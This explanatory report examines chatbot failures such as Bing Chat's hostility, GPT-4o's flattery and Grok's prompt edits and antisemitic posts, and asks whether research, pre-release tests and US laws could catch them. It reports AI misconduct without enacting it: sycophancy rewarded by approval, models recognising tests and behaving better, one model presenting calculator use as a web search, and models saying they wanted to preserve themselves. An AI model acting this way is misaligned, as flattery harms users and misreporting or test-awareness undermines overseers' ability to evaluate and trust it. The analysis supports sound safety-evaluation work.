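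For chatbots, the equivalent of the judge might be a person who can edit the prompt, a manager who can overrule the testers or a user who stays for six hours. Alignment research left such people out more in some episodes than in others. Cotra's account of approval centres on the fallible human evaluator, so it covers much of what went wrong with GPT-4o, but it leaves out the launch meeting where OpenAI put good A/B results ahead of its testers' unease. Janus's account covers the text a model receives, which mattered greatly for Bing Chat, but not Microsoft's decision to let search results supply that text or to allow two-hour conversations.

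The criticism applies most strongly to Grok, because no study of the model's weights would have revealed that an employee could change its instructions without review. The image feature is a similar case. It also fits another trap that Selbst and colleagues describe, the solutionism trap, which is overlooking the possibility that the best answer may be not to use the technology. xAI could have chosen not to offer a button for editing strangers' photos.

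Alignment research considers the feedback a company chooses as well as the model itself. One of its central ideas is *reward misspecification*, in which the reward signal fails to capture what the developers want. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes this an early step in its account of how advanced AI could go wrong. In that account, a model trained on a misspecified reward would knowingly exploit the error once it understood its own situation. A thumbs-up button that rewards flattery is a clear case of a misspecified reward, even if GPT-4o had no understanding of the error.

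The reply works for the April 2025 update but is less convincing for products that did what their makers had asked. Cotra's eight-year-old wants a good chief executive but can't recognise one. Meta wanted people to use its characters more, measured that use, and increased it with most versions. If the extra use was bad for some people, the reward matched the company's goal but not those people's interests. Better measurement would not remove that conflict, though a company that cared about it could change the goal.

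Reward misspecification also doesn't cover an unauthorised prompt edit, because no reward was involved. A definition broad enough to include any bad choice of objective by anyone would apply to every corporate scandal, so it couldn't predict any particular one.

The framing trap has the same weakness, because a critic can always name something outside the analysis after it turns out to matter. Selbst and colleagues accept that including every relevant person and institution would make analysis impossible, and they recommend including at least one technical part and one social part. That could have meant studying GPT-4o's reward signal together with the rule for approving a launch, or Grok's response to instructions together with the list of people allowed to write them. This advice is useful for deciding where to look, but not for predicting what will be found there, and their 2019 paper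 did not forecast any of the chatbot failures.

### The record for each episode

The warnings closest in time to the failures came from people who had used the products, such as Deepa Gupta in India and OpenAI's testers. Researchers were better at describing tendencies. In the table, "missed" means that none of the works above described the failure, though someone else may have.

| Episode | Alignment research | Research on present harms and human–computer interaction |
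|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat's hostility, February 2023 | Partly predicted: models can slip into many characters, and larger ones more often said they wanted to preserve themselves. The sycophancy results suggested agreement, not quarrels. | Partly predicted: earlier chatbots had seemed flirtatious and answered abuse with aggression. The effect of search results about the chatbot itself was missed. |
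| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Predicted: training on approval can teach a model to please people at their expense. The date and the product were unknown. | Partly predicted: a companion might tell people what they want to hear, and measures of engagement ignored safety. |
| Edits to Grok's politics, February and May 2025 | Missed | Missed: the warnings concerned malicious users and biased training text. |
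| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Partly predicted: a model tends to continue the kind of text it receives. | Partly predicted: Tay had produced offensive language, and chatbots could agree with hateful users. The role of the operator's instructions was missed. |
| Grok's image editing, from December 2025 | Missed: these works concerned text or more general risks. | Missed: these works mainly concerned text. |
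| Dependence on companion chatbots | Partly predicted: a model rewarded for its audience may do harmful things to attract one. | Predicted: people become attached to human-like programs, and training for engagement could encourage excessive use. How often this causes serious harm is still unknown. |

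## Would today's tests and laws catch such failures before release?

Several companies now test for some of these failures before they release a chatbot, but many of their tests examine the model without the rest of the product. OpenAI leaves out ChatGPT's extra safeguards when it runs the main safety tests reported in the system cards it publishes with new models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), it does this to ensure that the model's own behaviour is good enough.

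### Testing the model and testing the product

Testing a model on its own can make the product look worse than it is. The August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did worse than its predecessor on sexual content, but ChatGPT has a further safeguard against graphic material. Such tests can also miss problems caused by the prompt, retrieved text or an hour of earlier conversation.

Tests that use only single messages can make two models look almost equally safe when they perform very differently in longer conversations. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2 per cent of single messages about suicide and self-harm, but in only 56 per cent of longer conversations. The newer Opus 4.5 scored 98.6 and 86 per cent. The two tests used different material, so length may not explain the whole drop.

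*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, tests its customer-service chatbot as a whole. The chatbot talks to simulated customers, and its tools return invented data in the same format as the real data. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes. One configuration lacked a parser, the code that turns the model's written request for a tool into a real action. These tests caught that fault, which no test of the weights could have found.

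The table lists the test most likely to have exposed each of the main failures, and what that test would have needed to work.

| Failure | Most useful test | What the test would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat's hostility | Long simulated arguments, with web search turned on | A rude simulated user, and search results about the chatbot itself |
| GPT-4o's flattery | A sycophancy test of the model | A rule that a bad score can stop the release |
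| Edits to Grok's prompt in February and May 2025 | A short automatic test after every edit | Software that rejects untested edits |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Replies to hateful threads on X | The complete text that the public account receives, including instructions from old code |
| Grok's image editing | Testers asking it to undress strangers | Managers willing to withhold the feature |
| Dependence on companion chatbots | A trial lasting months | A gradual release, since few companies would delay a launch that long |

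GPT-4o's flattery is the clearest case that a test of the model alone could have caught.

### Long conversations with simulated users

OpenAI now tests its models in long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. A simulated user responds to the chatbot, and a grader checks each of the chatbot's replies against OpenAI's policies. The score is the share of replies that comply. OpenAI makes these conversations deliberately difficult, so the scores don't measure how often ChatGPT fails ordinary users.

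On 6 August 2026 OpenAI began replacing GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's everyday model, with new versions of GPT-5.6. A June update to GPT-5.5 Instant had greatly improved its self-harm score, but the new Sol model scored worse than the updated version on all three subjects.

| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.6% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
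| Emotional reliance | 96.5% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 83.9% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

The share of replies about self-harm that broke the rules tripled, from 3.3 to 9.9 per cent. OpenAI described this change as statistically significant and released the model anyway. It noted that trials with real users had shown no increase in bad replies on any of the three subjects, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

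Trials with real users are useful but poor at detecting rare failures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) acknowledges that such measurements have wide error bars because A/B tests are small and bad replies are very rare. Suppose a new model raises the rate of bad replies from 10 to 15 per 100,000. A trial with 100,000 replies from each model would find about five more bad replies from the new one, but two equally safe models would differ by at least that much by chance in about three trials out of ten. OpenAI did not give the size of its August trial, so we can't tell how reassuring the result is.

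Lower scores had not stopped earlier releases either. GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than its predecessors on emotional reliance, and its Instant version may also have done worse with real users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports another drop on emotional reliance, too small to be statistically significant. Some of these losses were temporary. GPT-5.2 scored better than GPT-5.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports gains over GPT-5.6 Sol on all three subjects. Companies publish system cards for models they release, so the cards are a poor guide to how often a bad score has stopped a release.

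The blogger thezvi objects in *GPT 5.5* that these scores measure only whether the model broke OpenAI's policy. A model could comply perfectly with a bad policy, such as Meta's old rules on flirting with children.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has also begun to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, using a method described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model wrote the next reply, and automatic graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers checked the forecast by running the same graders on real conversations. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series.

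Because the replayed conversations come from real use, the model is less likely to detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real ones and nearly all conventional tests.

The replay forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5. When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least that factor, they correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84 per cent of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the only model forecast before the researchers saw the results, they were no better overall than assuming nothing would change.

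The replay's forecast for emotional reliance was far too low. The previous model had broken OpenAI's rules on this in 12.6 of every 100,000 replies, and the replay forecast a rate of 10.6 for GPT-5.4. The actual rate was 32.1. Someone using the forecast to decide whether to release the model would have expected a slight improvement, but the rate more than doubled.

The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay software and the live product, not from changes in what users asked. OpenAI has since fixed what it thinks was the main difference, but the errors show that a forecast's accuracy can depend heavily on how closely the replay matches the product around the model.

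None of the 20 behaviours was sycophancy. A replay could probably have revealed GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, but only if OpenAI had set a grader to count it or an open-ended search had found it. The researchers tried such a search on GPT-5.1 after its release and found one unexpected behaviour. The model had been using its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search.

The method can't measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. It also needs old conversations that resemble the new ones, so it would have helped little with Grok's image-editing button, which let people make a new kind of request. And it generates only one new reply per conversation, so if the old model calmed an angry user down, the test can't show whether the new model would have made the argument worse. In early experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful benefit from simulating more turns,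 but its models' usual misbehaviours may depend less on a long argument than Bing Chat's did.

Outsiders can't easily repeat the test, because ChatGPT conversations are private. When the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. They could still identify which of two models would do better 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. An independent evaluator could use WildChat to look for large problems, but not to check a close decision.

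### OpenAI's promises since 2025

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's personality as reasons to block a release. It has at least partly kept some of its promises.

OpenAI made tests for emotional reliance and signs of psychosis or mania standard in October 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says that an update made with help from more than 170 mental health experts reduced inadequate responses by 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI also publishes more about smaller changes. In May 2025 it described its safety tests in system cards for "big new launches", but the August 2026 card covers an update to an existing model family and gives scores for two earlier updates.

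The record on sycophancy is less clear. The system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, listed less sycophancy among the model's significant advances. But the GPT-5.1 addendum doesn't discuss it, and the August 2026 card has no section on it, though it has sections on hallucinations, medical answers and attempts to bypass safeguards. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy privately. *FIGS* found that eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, were often sycophantic, so the problem has not gone away.

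Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. In June 2026, it reported that Sonnet 5 was also markedly less sycophantic, but had a reservation about "wet blanket" responses. A company that tests only for flattery could easily end up with a chatbot that is too discouraging.

Some of OpenAI's tests can now block a model. Before staff could use GPT-6 Astra widely, it had to pass what OpenAI calls "blocking alignment evaluations". OpenAI introduced these because of the model's hacking skills and its ability to act without supervision, so they address a different danger from flattery or dependence. The August release suggests that even a significantly worse result on self-harm does not automatically stop an update to ChatGPT. Releasing it may have been reasonable if the trials with users were large enough.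 But in April 2025 OpenAI had also trusted a good result with users over warning signs in another test.

### Who can change a live prompt?

A company can test a product thoroughly and then change it the next day. In June 2026, Anthropic found that a new model, released as Mythos 5 and Fable 5, handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than before. It dealt with this mainly by editing the system prompt on claude.ai, and said it would work on the problem in future training. A month later, Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in that prompt than without them.

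Those results show that prompt edits can be an effective safety measure and that companies can test them. They also mean that shortening the prompt to save money could bring the old problem back. Businesses that use the same model through the API have to write and test their own instructions.

A company that tests only new models would miss changes in behaviour between releases, which can matter as much as the releases themselves. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical behaviour they tracked, the rate varied more while one model was in ChatGPT than between one model and the next. They could not separate the effects of prompt edits from those of other adjustments and changes in how people used the product.

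xAI promised to require review after the unreviewed edits to Grok's prompt in February and May 2025. That rule did not prevent the failure in July, which followed a software update and not a deliberate edit. To catch that, xAI would have had to check the complete text reaching the model after every software change, as well as every deliberate edit to the prompt.

Review also may not involve a test. A second employee might read an instruction to match the tone of a post and see nothing wrong with it. Nubank's experience suggests that running 100 simulated conversations after an edit would cause little delay. If an edit made 3 per cent of conversations go wrong, such a test would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one failure. If it made one in 1,000 go wrong, the chance would be only about 10 per cent. The test would probably have caught the edit that made Grok talk about South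 Africa when asked about baseball. It would have caught the instruction protecting Musk only if one of the simulated users had asked about him.

Publishing prompts lets outsiders do some of this checking. Willison used xAI's GitHub page to find the exact lines the company added in July 2025 to stop Grok 4 from adopting the name "MechaHitler". In those lines, xAI instructed the model not to trust outside sources about its identity and to avoid searching for them. xAI later added the words "even when asked", which suggests that the first version was incomplete.

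But the published prompts were incomplete that month, since they did not include the old instructions that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts. It is also hard to verify that they are current, because the date on GitHub records when xAI published a text, not when Grok started or stopped using it. Even a complete and current prompt would not show the posts that Grok retrieves, the filters on its replies, the results of any tests, or who approved an edit. An independent auditor with access to xAI's logs could check these things.

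### Laws for products and laws for models

The first US laws on companion chatbots regulate the product, regardless of who trained the model. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Operators must have a way to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services. They must also tell users, at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours after that, that they are talking to an AI. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains that the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users can't sue under the law.

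The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which has applied since 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service, as well as many video-game characters and voice assistants. ChatGPT could fall within the definition because some people use it as a confidant, though OpenAI could argue that it is a general assistant.

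The operator must publish details of how it prevents its chatbot from producing content about suicide and self-harm. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. From July 2027 it must also report each year how often it referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

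These duties could help a teenager in a crisis, but neither law, as described here, requires an operator to measure flattery, test long conversations before a release, or stop rewarding a model for keeping people talking. A chatbot as sycophantic as GPT-4o could comply fully with SB 243. The annual reports will count referrals to crisis services, but a high count could mean either that many users were in distress or that the chatbot detected distress well.

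California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead regulate the developers of the most powerful models. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026) and requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

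SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That definition fits a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, one of the dangers Anthropic (2026) assesses under its compliance framework, but not a chatbot that harms many people one at a time. Even if a court found that a chatbot had contributed to 60 separate suicides, they would not obviously count as one incident. A company could therefore follow both kinds of law and still release a model like the April 2025 version of GPT-4o.

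These laws have seen too little enforcement to judge how well they work. The large state cases against OpenAI and SpaceX rely mainly on older consumer protection laws, which apply after a company has misled or harmed people. They may lead companies to test more carefully, but they don't specify which tests to run.

Companies object that broad rules could deprive people of useful services. OpenAI argues in its August 2026 card that AI can help teenagers learn, create and solve problems. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's use of companion chatbots, because he thought it might amount to a ban for minors. Lawsuits could also become expensive, since an operator would owe at least $10 million if 10,000 minors could each show that a missing reminder had injured them. A cautious company might respond by ending every conversation about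 sadness, which could leave some users with nobody to talk to.

This objection applies more strongly to banning features than to the current duties. A notice every three hours and a referral to a crisis line are small burdens, and SB 243 exempts many ordinary business chatbots. A New York bill would go further by prohibiting companion features considered unsafe for minors. Its effect would depend on which features it covered. Banning chatbots from begging children to stay would remove much less than banning them from remembering earlier conversations.

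Better evidence may come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. Lennett (2025), in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*, explains that the agency can use such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC asked how the companies test for harm before and after release and how they approve characters. It also asked how they make money from engagement, according to Loeb & Loeb. Outsiders can rarely learn which measures a company used to choose between two versions of a chatbot, and the answers could reveal them.

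By June 2026, at least seven states had restricted how chatbots interact with minors, according to MLex (2026), but the FTC had not yet published its report on the chatbot industry. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Miller and Swift (2026), in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*, that the debate relied on anecdotes and prominent incidents and lawmakers needed empirical evidence. He said the agency had deliberately limited its study to a few companies because he did not want to publish a report on an industry that had already changed.
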